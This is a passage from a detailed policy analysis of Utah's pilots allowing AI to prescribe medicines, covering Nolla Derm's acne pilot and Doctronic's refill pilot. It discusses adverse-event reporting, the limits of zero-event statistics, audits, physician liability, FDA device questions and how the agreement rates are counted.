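| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Back home, he reports the hospital stay in his weekly check-in |
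| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | A Nolla physician reads his answer and judges the event severe |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. or 3 p.m. | Nolla's 24 hours run out |

The FAQ doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin, but Nolla can't report something it doesn't know about. In this example, the state could learn of the reaction almost six days after it started without Nolla missing the deadline. If the AI was issuing 1,000 prescriptions a month, it could have issued nearly 200 more in that time.

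The two possible deadlines on Wednesday depend on whether Nolla "knows" when David's answer arrives or when somebody reads it. Counting from when the answer arrives is the better rule, because otherwise a company could gain time by checking its messages less often.

Nolla can switch off autonomous prescribing as soon as it recognizes a severe event, without waiting for the state to reply. This pause makes little difference in Stage 1, because two physicians already approve every prescription. In Stage 2, a physician already reviews every case after the prescription is issued, so the pause only requires moving that review to before it is issued.

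Stage 3 is harder because, at 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians would go from reviewing about 100 to reviewing all of them. If each review takes three minutes, the work rises from 5 hours a month to 50, or to 100 if the state requires two physicians again. The FAQ specifies "100% human physician review" but not the number of reviewers. Nolla would need physicians on call, or patients would have to wait.

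According to Nonalgorithmic, the state's draft law on clinical AI would not count a review as meaningful if the clinician has too many cases or too little time to judge each one. The draft also excludes arrangements in which a prescription goes ahead unless the clinician stops it. A sensible pause would meet both requirements.

The FAQ does not say who decides when the pause ends. The state must approve each move to a lighter stage in writing, so it would be odd if Nolla could return to one on its own. The company's proposal may specify this, because the Utah Department of Commerce asks applicants, in its guide *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, to describe how they will monitor adverse events and when they will roll a pilot back to an earlier phase.

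A pause also does not protect patients who already have the medicine. Suppose David had ulcerative colitis, which should have ruled out clindamycin, and the questionnaire never asked about it. Other patients with bowel disease could be using the same gel. Nolla would need to find everyone the AI had prescribed clindamycin and ask them about bowel disease. The Office's summary does not mention this step, which could protect more people than the pause.

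### How Nolla could find out

Doctors and patients leave most drug reactions unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reactions found by other means with those in official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% of reactions were missing from the official systems. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

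Nolla should do much better than that. Those systems mostly relied on busy clinicians to volunteer reports, whereas Nolla contacts its patients every week and its contract requires it to report. But patients still have to tell Nolla about the harm. In *Patient-Reported Medication Symptoms in Primary Care*, Weingart and colleagues (2005) surveyed 661 patients, who blamed 286 symptoms on their medicines and had told their doctors about 69% of those symptoms.

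The weekly check-in is Nolla's best source of harm reports, and its wording could greatly change the results. Bent, Padula and Avins (2006), in *Better Ways to Question Patients about Adverse Medical Events*, randomly assigned 214 men to different questionnaires after a month on a placebo. Of the men asked an open question, 14% reported a problem, compared with 77% of those given a checklist of 53 common side effects. None had taken an active drug, so the checklist also picks up a lot of ordinary ill health. For Nolla, a short list would probably work best: swelling, trouble breathing, severe diarrhea, a possible pregnancy, and any visit to a hospital or another doctor.

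Check-ins miss patients who leave. Someone whose face burns may throw the cream away and cancel a $4.99 subscription. Nolla could learn of many of these cases by asking patients why they are cancelling and sending one more message a few weeks later.

Messaging or calling Nolla's physicians helps patients who suspect the medicine is harming them. David didn't suspect it, so he had no reason to call. The hospital that treated him might not know he was in the pilot, and it has no contract with the state that requires it to report what happened.

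The Office requires every company whose pilot includes prescriptions to give pharmacists a direct line to one of the company's licensed professionals. A local pharmacist might notice an allergy or a conflicting prescription before the patient uses the cream. Pharmacists are less likely to hear about a reaction afterwards, and patients who get their medicine by mail may never speak to one.

Patients can also complain directly to the state. The Office takes general concerns about a pilot, the Division of Professional Licensing takes complaints about a licensed practitioner, and the Division of Consumer Protection handles deceptive business practices. Most patients will not know where to complain, so the app should give them the Office's address.

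These complaints are especially valuable because they don't pass through Nolla. Suppose five patients each report a reaction to the state, and only two of those reactions appear in Nolla's records. That would suggest Nolla learns of about 40% of reactions, so if its records listed 20, the real number might be about 50. Five complaints are too few for a reliable estimate, and people who write to a regulator are not typical patients, but a gap that large would justify an audit.

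### What zero serious events can show

In the earlier example of 100 patients, zero serious adverse events was compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained the general rule in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If each patient has a probability *p* of a serious event, the chance that none of *n* patients has one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the upper end of the 95% confidence range.

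That calculation assumes that Nolla learns of every event. If it learns of only half, the limit doubles:

| Patients with no reported serious event | Upper limit if Nolla learns of every event | Upper limit if it learns of half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

If Stage 2 ends with 500 patients instead of 600, the limit is 0.6%.

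Serious reactions to acne creams are probably far rarer than any of the limits in the first two rows. In 2014 the FDA warned about severe allergic reactions to nonprescription acne products containing benzoyl peroxide or salicylic acid. It had found 131 cases since 1969, none of them fatal. Even if 99% of cases had gone unreported, the total would be about 13,000 in more than 40 years, among many millions of users. The drugs the Office names for Nolla are different, but there is little reason to expect their rate to be much higher.

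If the true rate of serious reactions is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one among 600 patients is about 6%. If the AI's mistakes made such reactions ten times as common, there would still be a 55% chance of seeing none. Detecting a doubling of the rate would take about 100,000 patients. Seeing no serious reactions is therefore weak evidence of safety. The same caution applies to Doctronic's refill pilot, where ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* says no adverse events were reported in the early months.

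Stage 1 is also too short to reveal some harms. If patients join evenly over its four weeks, they will have had their creams for an average of two weeks when it ends. That is long enough to detect irritation but much too short to detect a birth defect, and bowel inflammation from an antibiotic can begin after treatment has stopped.

The state would learn more from harms that are common enough to measure. If 60 of 600 patients stopped treatment because of irritation, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 13%. Nolla could compare that with the rate among patients whose treatment a physician chose. A rate of 25% would be a clear warning that the AI was choosing creams that were too strong or explaining them badly.

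### Monthly figures and outside audits

Nolla sends the state a safety summary each month and a longer operational report each quarter. The Office says these track how often physicians agree with the AI, how often hard stops block a patient, how many cases the AI escalates, and what users complain about. In the quarterly report, Nolla also interprets trends and describes the lessons it has learned. The company and the Office meet every month to review the accumulated data and consider changes to the contract.

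Some of these numbers could reveal problems that wouldn't show up in a count of serious events. For example, if 4% of applicants said they were pregnant in the first month and none did in the third, the most likely explanation would be a broken question. The state would need both the number of applicants and the number of blocked patients to notice this.

Nearly all of these figures come from Nolla, so somebody has to check them. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires the Office to perform "regular audits" while a contract is in force, but does not specify how often they must happen or what they must include. The Office says it verifies the key figures, starting with safety. For adverse events, the most useful check would be to search patients' messages for words such as "hospital", "swelling" and "pregnant", and see whether each case appears in Nolla's reports.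 Checking only the reports would miss any event Nolla left out.

According to the FAQ, outside technical auditing firms and academic health organizations review records of the AI's decisions with patients' identities removed, and try to break the system's safety rules. The contract lets Nolla share patient data with auditors the Office has vetted, as long as individual records used for outside validation are de-identified.

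Removing identities protects patients, but it makes this audit harder. Auditors can use a log to check that a patient answered "yes" to the pregnancy question and that the software blocked the prescription, but they need the photographs to check whether a severity score of 3.2 was right, and federal privacy rules treat full-face photographs as identifying. Nolla could give auditors cropped images of skin, or have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. The auditors also can't call patients to ask about unreported reactions, so the Office or Nolla would have to do that for them.

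In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticized the Doctronic pilot, Utah's first for prescribing, for having no plans for independent evaluation after launch or for publishing the company's own findings. The arrangements the Office now describes address both criticisms on paper, but the FAQ does not specify who the auditors are, how often they work, or who pays them, and it includes no commitment to publish their findings.

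### What the public and the Legislature will see

The Office expects companies to publish a report or announcement with each quarterly report. At minimum, this public document should give the pilot's current stage, the date of each move between stages and the results that justified the move. It should also include the disagreement rate alongside its human baseline and the general description of disputed cases.

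That list covers agreement well but omits harm. A company could meet the minimum without publishing how many patients had an adverse event, how many complained, or whether the state had paused the pilot. Companies already have to give the state some of this information. Legion Health's monthly reports on its refill pilot, for example, must include complaints and adverse health outcomes, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Publishing the totals would take very little work and would not identify anyone if Nolla grouped very small numbers.

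The Office points out that the contracts are public, so anyone can see what a company has to report. This helps people judge the rules, but a prospective patient can't learn from the contracts how many people have had a bad reaction.

As of early December 2026, neither Nolla nor the Office appears to have published any results from the acne pilot. If the pilot started on 5 October, the first public report is not due until after its first quarter ends in early January 2027.

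Utah Code requires the Office to report to the Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee before 30 November each year on the program's findings and outcomes, the contracts the Office has signed and any laws it recommends. The 2026 report could cover at most eight weeks of Nolla's pilot. The next is due by the end of November 2027, almost two months after the pilot's first term ends and too late to inform a decision on extending it.

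Legislators will probably have to vote on clinical AI even sooner. The Office's draft law is for the 2027 session, which runs from January to early March, when Nolla will have completed only one quarter. Unless legislators ask for the monthly figures, they may have little more than the first public report, which is not required to mention adverse events.

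## Who is responsible if a prescription causes harm

Every prescription in Nolla's pilot carries a licensed physician's name, even in Stage 3, when physicians see only a sample of cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls that physician the "prescriber of record". The pharmacy receives the order under the physician's license and National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number that identifies US clinicians. An injured patient therefore has a named physician to pursue as well as a company.

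Before enrolling its first patient, the company must also either buy malpractice and professional liability insurance that explicitly covers the AI's clinical decisions or self-insure by paying claims from its own funds. Without explicit cover, an ordinary malpractice insurer might refuse to pay for a decision that no clinician made. Self-insurance protects patients only if the company has enough money to pay their claims. One patient with permanent bowel damage could claim a large part of the $4.5 million that Nolla raised for its American launch. The Office's FAQ does not give a minimum amount or specify which option Nolla chose.

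Section 6(B)(3) of Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy bars the company from using its customer terms to "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Doctronic's earlier contract with the Office, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, has no such ban. Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor on the Office's advisory network, pointed out in a commentary that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, according to Stanford Health Policy's summary, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Nolla's contract does not clearly rule out mandatory arbitration, which would leave Nolla liable but move the dispute from a court to a private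 arbitrator.

Patients keep their right to sue. Section 4(D) preserves "any legally available remedy" for a user or third party who suffers physical harm, whereas Doctronic's contract covers harm of any kind. Section 4(D) doesn't cover someone whose photographs leaked from Nolla or who paid for months of useless cream, but they probably don't need it because other laws still apply.

Under the Utah Code, the state is not responsible for claims or losses arising from a company's participation, and signing a mitigation agreement is not an endorsement. A patient who argues that Utah should never have allowed the software would therefore find it very hard to recover anything from the state.

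### David's claim

Suppose again that David, the hypothetical patient who was hospitalized after using a clindamycin gel, has ulcerative colitis and Nolla's questionnaire had no question about it. He joined in Stage 3 and his case was not in the monthly sample, so no physician saw it before he fell ill. He wants compensation for his hospital bill and lost wages.

David would bring a malpractice claim against the prescriber of record. He would have to show that the physician owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague, and so caused his injury. The physician would reply that they had never met David, opened his file or chosen the gel, but a court could well decide that putting one's name on a prescription creates the duty, and that doing so without checking the patient breaches it. David could also show causation fairly easily, because a careful physician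 reading his file would have noticed that nobody had asked about bowel disease.

His claim against Nolla is stronger. The contract makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and leaving out a warning printed on the drug's label is an obvious failure. If the prescriber is Nolla's employee, the company will normally be liable for that physician's negligence too. This is less certain if the physician is an independent contractor.

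David could also argue that the app is a defective product, and he might then not have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward. The choice of claim can affect how much he recovers, because many states cap some damages in malpractice cases but not in product cases.

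David did not sign the mitigation agreement, so he probably can't sue to enforce it, but he can use it as evidence. If Schedule B required the app to ask about bowel disease, Nolla would struggle to argue that it had been careful. Otherwise, Nolla could point out that the state's reviewers had also missed the problem, which would help it a little but would not excuse the omission.

The physicians who reviewed that month's sample are the least likely to pay damages, because they never saw David's file. He would have a stronger case against them if one of them had noticed the missing question in another patient's file and said nothing, but courts are often reluctant to find that a physician owed a duty to someone they never treated. In Stage 1, two physicians would have personally approved the gel, and both would be obvious defendants.

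Small changes in the facts make a large difference:

| What happened | David's strongest claim |
|---|---|
| The app never asked about bowel disease | Against Nolla, for a badly designed questionnaire |
| David reported his colitis, but the AI prescribed the gel anyway | Against Nolla, for a missed hard stop |
| David reported his colitis, and a physician checking the sample overlooked it | Against Nolla, and against that physician for harm after the review |
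| The app asked, and David wrongly answered "no" | Probably none |
| David had no bowel disease, and the app had warned him of the risk | Probably none |

In the last case, the AI made a reasonable choice and David was unlucky, so he would probably have to bear the cost himself.

Even a strong claim may not be worth bringing. If David's losses come to $15,000, expert witnesses could cost more than he would recover, and a lawyer who works for a share of the award might turn him down. The insurance requirement and the ban on disclaimers will therefore help patients with severe injuries the most.

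### What the Division can do

The Division can discipline a physician whether or not a patient sues. Its sanctions run from a public reprimand to revoking a license. The Office says the licensing standards for the professionals responsible for a pilot are "untouched", but Doctronic's contract does not fit that description very well.

In that contract's Schedule A, the Division promises not to enforce the rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only role in a renewal is "being the named prescriber" and who does not "interact directly with a patient or other health care provider". If Nolla's Schedule A contains the same promise, David's prescriber could lose a malpractice suit and still face no discipline over the prescription.

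Without this promise, physicians could lose their licenses for doing what the state had invited them to do, and few would take part. But the condition about direct contact, read literally, gives physicians a bad incentive to stay out of a case, because they lose the protection if they answer a patient's question or phone a pharmacist. The state presumably meant that physicians who treat patients themselves must meet the usual standards. That is sensible, but the contract should say so more clearly.

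The promise would not protect a Stage 1 physician who carelessly approved a prescription, because that physician did more than allow their name to be used. The promise also depends on the company keeping to its contract. If Doctronic breaches its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the contract becomes void and the Division can use its normal powers.

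The Utah Code allows any company in the program to be removed immediately for breaking the law or its contract, and the company then faces all applicable civil and criminal penalties. Removal would probably hurt Nolla more than most fines, because it could no longer let the AI prescribe.

### Signing for a decision nobody reviewed

In Stage 3, most prescriptions could go out under the names of physicians who have not read them. The same issue arises in Doctronic's refill pilot. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) describes the system as prescribing "without physician involvement", although every order carries a physician's name. According to a statement quoted in Drug Topics (2026), the company's physician will remain the listed prescriber once the AI decides alone, and Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI creates.

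The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A prescriber of record in Stage 3 could easily end up in that position. The physician can refuse to take part or press for changes to the software, but cannot stop an individual prescription before it goes out.

The state says physicians control the AI through its rules. In the refill pilots, according to the Office, a licensed physician approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". The Office does not repeat this for Nolla, but the same reasoning presumably applies.

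Standing orders are a respectable precedent for this arrangement. They let nurses vaccinate anyone who meets a physician's criteria, without the physician seeing each patient. The physician is responsible for the criteria and the nurse for applying them properly. Nolla's AI does the nurse's job here, but it has no license that could be revoked and no money to pay damages. Someone else must take on the AI's share of the responsibility, and the company is the most sensible choice.

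The comparison works better for choosing a cream than for making a diagnosis. A physician can decide in advance that adults with mild acne and no contraindications should get tretinoin, but not whether the rash in a particular photograph is acne. The prescriber of record also may not have helped write the protocol, since it is part of the company's proposal.

It would be fairer to make Nolla primarily liable for cases that no physician reviewed, and to require it to cover the named physician's legal costs and damages. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports a similar effort at the federal level, where groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for their devices' safety and performance. They argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate the devices. These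 groups have an obvious interest in reducing doctors' liability, but their argument is a good one for Stage 3, where Nolla controls both the software and the questionnaire.

Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, favors licensing the AI itself, testing its competence before it starts and monitoring it afterwards. Regulators could then suspend the AI as they would a physician. Insurance would still be needed to compensate injured patients.

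### Is Nolla Derm a medical device?

Utah's relief does not bind the FDA. The federal definition of a medical device includes software intended to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it is meant for health professionals who can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify. The FDA updated its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Under that guidance, the FDA considers whether software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

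Nolla Derm analyzes photographs of patients' faces to diagnose acne, and in Stages 2 and 3 it prescribes before any professional reviews the case. It seems to fail the exemption on at least two grounds. Sara Gerke and two colleagues argued in the New England Journal of Medicine that even Doctronic's refill tool "should probably be considered a device", in a passage quoted by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Bressman reads the FDA's guidance the same way. The argument is stronger for Nolla because its software also makes the diagnosis.

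Doctronic's executives, by contrast, consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. States do license the people who practice medicine, but a tool can be part of medical practice and still be a medical device, as software that reads CT scans is.

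Nolla's contract with Utah makes the company responsible for getting any FDA authorization it needs. If Nolla operated without a required authorization, David could cite that in court as evidence of negligence. Nolla would also lack the protection from many state-law claims that FDA approval gives makers of some high-risk devices.

### Who may prescribe under federal law

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Dispensing without a valid order makes the drug "misbranded", which can bring civil or criminal penalties, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. The pharmacy that fills the prescription could also be at risk.

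In the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Paper: Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*, an interview about her article, Gerke said the plain text of this law requires a licensed human. She also thought a human clinician probably has to be involved in deciding whether to refill a drug. The case for human involvement is at least as strong for a first prescription. On her reading, Stage 1 satisfies the law because two physicians approve each prescription, but it is doubtful that Stages 2 and 3 do.

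Utah could reply that the prescriber of record, a licensed practitioner, issues every order. If anything keeps the later stages within federal law, then, it may be the physician's name. Standing orders support this view because they show that a prescriber does not always have to assess each patient. However, a nurse or pharmacist usually applies a standing order, and Nolla has no licensed person in that role.

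A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the software. Even under this bill, Utah's permission alone would not be enough. Bressman wrote in April 2026 that the bill had not left committee.

### The FDA's position

The FDA has not settled how it will treat software like Nolla's. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). One proposed measure of risk is how independently the software acts, from providing information to acting fully autonomously. The FDA also asked whether AI agents need extra oversight when people have fewer chances to review their actions, which is close to the problem in Stage 3. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026)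 notes that the paper changes no policy and does not address whether its ideas fit within the agency's legal authority.

The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Some lawyers question how far its authority extends over devices that can do a doctor's work, Law360 reports in *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

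In July 2026 UpDoc announced that the FDA had authorized a product similar to Nolla's, software that uses a language model to help patients manage diabetes medication. The software follows protocols that clinicians define, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM*. The authorization does not extend to Nolla, but it makes it harder to argue that the FDA has no workable route for such products.

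As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have commented publicly on Nolla's pilot or taken action against any of Utah's prescribing pilots. Law360 reported that some legal experts believe the agency is choosing not to oversee AI chatbots. The FDA's inaction does not make the pilots lawful, and the agency could still act against Nolla while the company's contract with Utah is in force. The Office says it coordinates with federal partners, but it has not announced any federal approval of the pilot.

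### Patient data and advertising

Nolla may not sell, lease, license or otherwise transfer patients' data to third parties, including metadata derived from it. The contract makes exceptions for:

- technical providers, such as cloud companies, that work on Nolla's behalf
- pharmacies and clinicians who need the data to provide treatment
- the state and the auditors it has vetted
- disclosures that a law, court order or subpoena requires
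- anyone the patient explicitly chooses.

Nolla may advertise products to patients in the app if it clearly labels the advertisements and discloses any sponsorship or business relationship behind them. An advertisement for a moisturizer could therefore appear beside a treatment plan, and some patients may mistake it for medical advice despite the label.

Doctronic's contract prohibits using patient data, even in anonymous form, for advertising or other commercial purposes. Nolla's data terms contain no such ban, so Nolla could use data about a patient's skin to decide which products to advertise to them, unless its proposal or health privacy law prevents it.

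## What Utah's earlier refill pilot shows

Doctronic's refill pilot, the first in which Utah let AI take part in prescribing, is the closest thing to a track record for Nolla's pilot. The software renews about 190 common medicines, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctronic and the state signed their contract in late October 2025, and Deseret News reported that the service went live in December. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

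Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic, a patient seeking a renewal verifies their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy dispensing records. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either renews the same drug at the same dose for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the request to a physician.

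Nolla's three stages closely resemble the three phases in this contract. Physicians approve every renewal in advance for Doctronic's first 250 patients (Phase 1), check every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 (Phase 2), and then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month (Phase 3). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports checks on only 10% of cases in Phase 2, but the contract is the better authority. The contract lists agreement between physicians and the AI as a measure, but sets no minimum level of agreement.

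### The test before launch

Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent care visits by video or phone. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

The urgent care study was weak evidence about refills, because urgent care is a different task. An urgent care patient has a new complaint, such as a sore throat, that the clinician has to diagnose. In a refill, the danger is that something has changed since a clinician chose the drug, such as the patient's kidneys failing or a new medicine interacting with the old one. Software could be excellent at diagnosing sore throats and still miss these changes. The study was arguably closer to Nolla's task than to Doctronic's, although it did not test acne photographs either.

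The 99.2% figure also depends on a loose definition of a match. The AI and the clinician named different leading diagnoses in about 95 of the 500 cases, but their treatment plans differed in only four. So at least 91 pairs of plans counted as matching despite different leading diagnoses. That can be reasonable, since rest and fluids suit many viral infections. But a comparison this loose could miss a wrong drug or dose, which is what matters in a refill.

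Doctronic's two founders helped write the study. A more useful test would have run the AI on several hundred old refill requests, including many that physicians had refused, and counted how many of those refusals it missed. Without such a test, Phase 1 was the first real trial of the AI on refills.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office recommending that it suspend the pilot immediately. The Board had learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. It also objected that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug, or spent years on a treatment that no longer suits them.

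The Office and the Division refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of their suggestions, but they did not dispute that the state had left the Board out.

The state probably did not need the Board's consent, since the Board only advises the Division, whose director signed the contract. It is still hard to see why nobody told the Board, because Doctronic's proposal had described the pilot as a chance for the Board to learn and had promised to share results with it.

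The two directors also complained about procedure. Eleven of the Board's 14 members had signed the letter, but the directors wrote that Utah's open meetings law allows such recommendations to come only from public meetings. They may be right about the law, but the procedural complaint doesn't affect whether the refills are safe.

The Board's claim about clinical judgment is too broad to describe ordinary medicine. In a memorandum on 6 May, the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that Utah pharmacists can already refill many drugs in an emergency without asking the prescriber. It added that in ordinary practices, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, though it acknowledged that precise national data are lacking.

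These comparisons are imperfect. An emergency refill is a stopgap, while Doctronic's AI can renew a drug for 90 days and then renew it again. The department also conceded that a patient's long-term record matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic mainly treats. The Board's argument is strong for a blood thinner, where the right decision may depend on a recent kidney test, but much weaker for cetirizine, an over-the-counter allergy pill also on Doctronic's list.

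The Office had the better case on whether to suspend the pilot. A physician was approving every renewal, so stopping in April would have removed little risk and ended data collection. But that argument applies only to Phase 1, and the Board was also worried about what would come after it. The reviewing physician also relies largely on what the AI has collected, and may not learn about a recent hospital stay if the AI never asks.

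In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to maintain its pressure and oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the AI is safe to work independently. This standard is demanding, but it could be met. Outside researchers could judge Phase 1 cases without seeing the AI's answers, and no patient would have to receive an unreviewed prescription.

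### New checks and two fewer drugs

The state kept the pilot running but proposed several changes in its May memorandum. The largest question was whether Doctronic should be required to have access to a patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts lists the drugs that pharmacies dispensed, but not blood test results or a doctor's notes.

The Office recommended that Doctronic ask patients, on their first or second visit, to share their record or book a free telehealth appointment, and ask anyone who declines both for a reason. It decided against a strict requirement, which could have shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The compromise is sensible, but a patient whose record would have changed the refill decision can still decline to share it.

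The Office was stricter about certain drugs. It wanted the AI to ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all help prevent blood clots. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also have to see a physician at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file. For the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, the Office proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These requirements are close to the reassessment the Board wanted, but they cover only the drugs that most need it.

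Two drugs have been removed from the list altogether, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ. One is flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several of the listed drugs, and after consultation with clinical experts, the May memorandum proposed removing flecainide. Flecainide had stayed on the list even though clinicians reviewed it before launch and had some riskier drugs removed, which is the best evidence that leaving the Board out had a downside.

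The other is butalbital, a sedative in a combination headache pill on Doctronic's list. The FAQ doesn't explain why it was removed. Butalbital can cause dependence, though, and the state had told the public that the AI would not handle "controlled or addictive substances".

### From 250 prescriptions to 250 in each group

The state also changed when Doctronic may leave Phase 1. According to the FAQ, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the Office must still approve the move. (The original contract counted 250 patients, which is not quite the same, because one patient can renew several drugs.)

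The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, including cardiovascular, mental health and women's health. If each class is a group, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can advance, nine times the previous requirement.

The change matters most for drugs that few patients take. Suppose that blood thinners make up 2% of renewals and that physicians find no mistakes in them:

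| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner renewals checked before the AI may send them itself | 5 | 250 |
| Renewals of all drugs by that point | 250 | 12,500 |
| Highest error rate for blood thinners that the clean record leaves plausible | 45% | 1.2% |

Under the old rule, the AI could have started renewing blood thinners on its own after physicians had checked about five such cases. Even if physicians found no errors, so few cases would be almost no evidence that the AI could renew these drugs safely.

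The new rule still has a gap because drugs in the same group can carry very different risks. The class that contains apixaban and rivaroxaban also contains aspirin. If most of its 250 prescriptions were for aspirin, the group could advance with little evidence about the more dangerous drugs. The rule also counts prescriptions whether or not the decisions were correct. The Office says Doctronic must also perform well against its benchmarks, but the contract sets no numbers for them.

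### What the results show

The state has published two sets of findings. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that the state knew of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to make the system fail had found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards greatly limit the risk to ordinary users.

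In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both reported the percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they would look like this:

| Step | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 720 |
| First physician agrees | 655 (91%) |
| First physician wants more information, but a second would renew | 43 |
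| Neither physician would renew yet | 22 |
| AI escalates the request | 280 |
| Physicians agree with the escalation | 193 (69%) |
| Physicians call the escalation overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate comes from adding the 43 to the 655. The second physician apparently looked only at cases that the first had held back, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also checked the 655 approved cases and held back 9% of them, both physicians would have approved about 83% of the AI's recommendations.

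Nolla's physicians must agree with its AI in at least 95% of cases. With the same AI and the same patients, Doctronic would meet that threshold under the counting method that gives 97% agreement, but not under those that give 91% or 83%. The choice of method could easily affect the result more than a real improvement in the software would.

According to the State of Utah, the Office told the Medical Licensing Board in its slides that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this, because they include second opinions only on cases the first physician held back.

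The results suggest that the AI errs on the side of caution. The Office welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would help patients who now wait unnecessarily for a physician, but the agreement rates from Phase 1 would then apply to an older version of the software. Physicians should therefore check the new version just as closely before it works alone.

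Fierce Healthcare cautioned that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. If there had been 250 requests, for example, the 91% would be based on 180 recommendations, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 86% and 94%. The Office has started an independent review.

There is even less evidence that the pilot helps patients. In January, the state said it was tracking whether patients take their medicines more regularly, how satisfied they are, and what the service costs or saves. After three months, the Office had only anecdotes, such as praise for the service being available at all hours and in several languages. It had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases.

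Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in Phase 1. Nolla could in theory complete its first two stages in 12 weeks, but Doctronic's experience suggests it may well take longer.

### When the first term ended

Doctronic's twelve-month term began when the last party signed, on 24 October 2025, so more than a month of it passed before any patient could use the service. Nolla's term began only at launch, which is better for a pilot meant to produce evidence.

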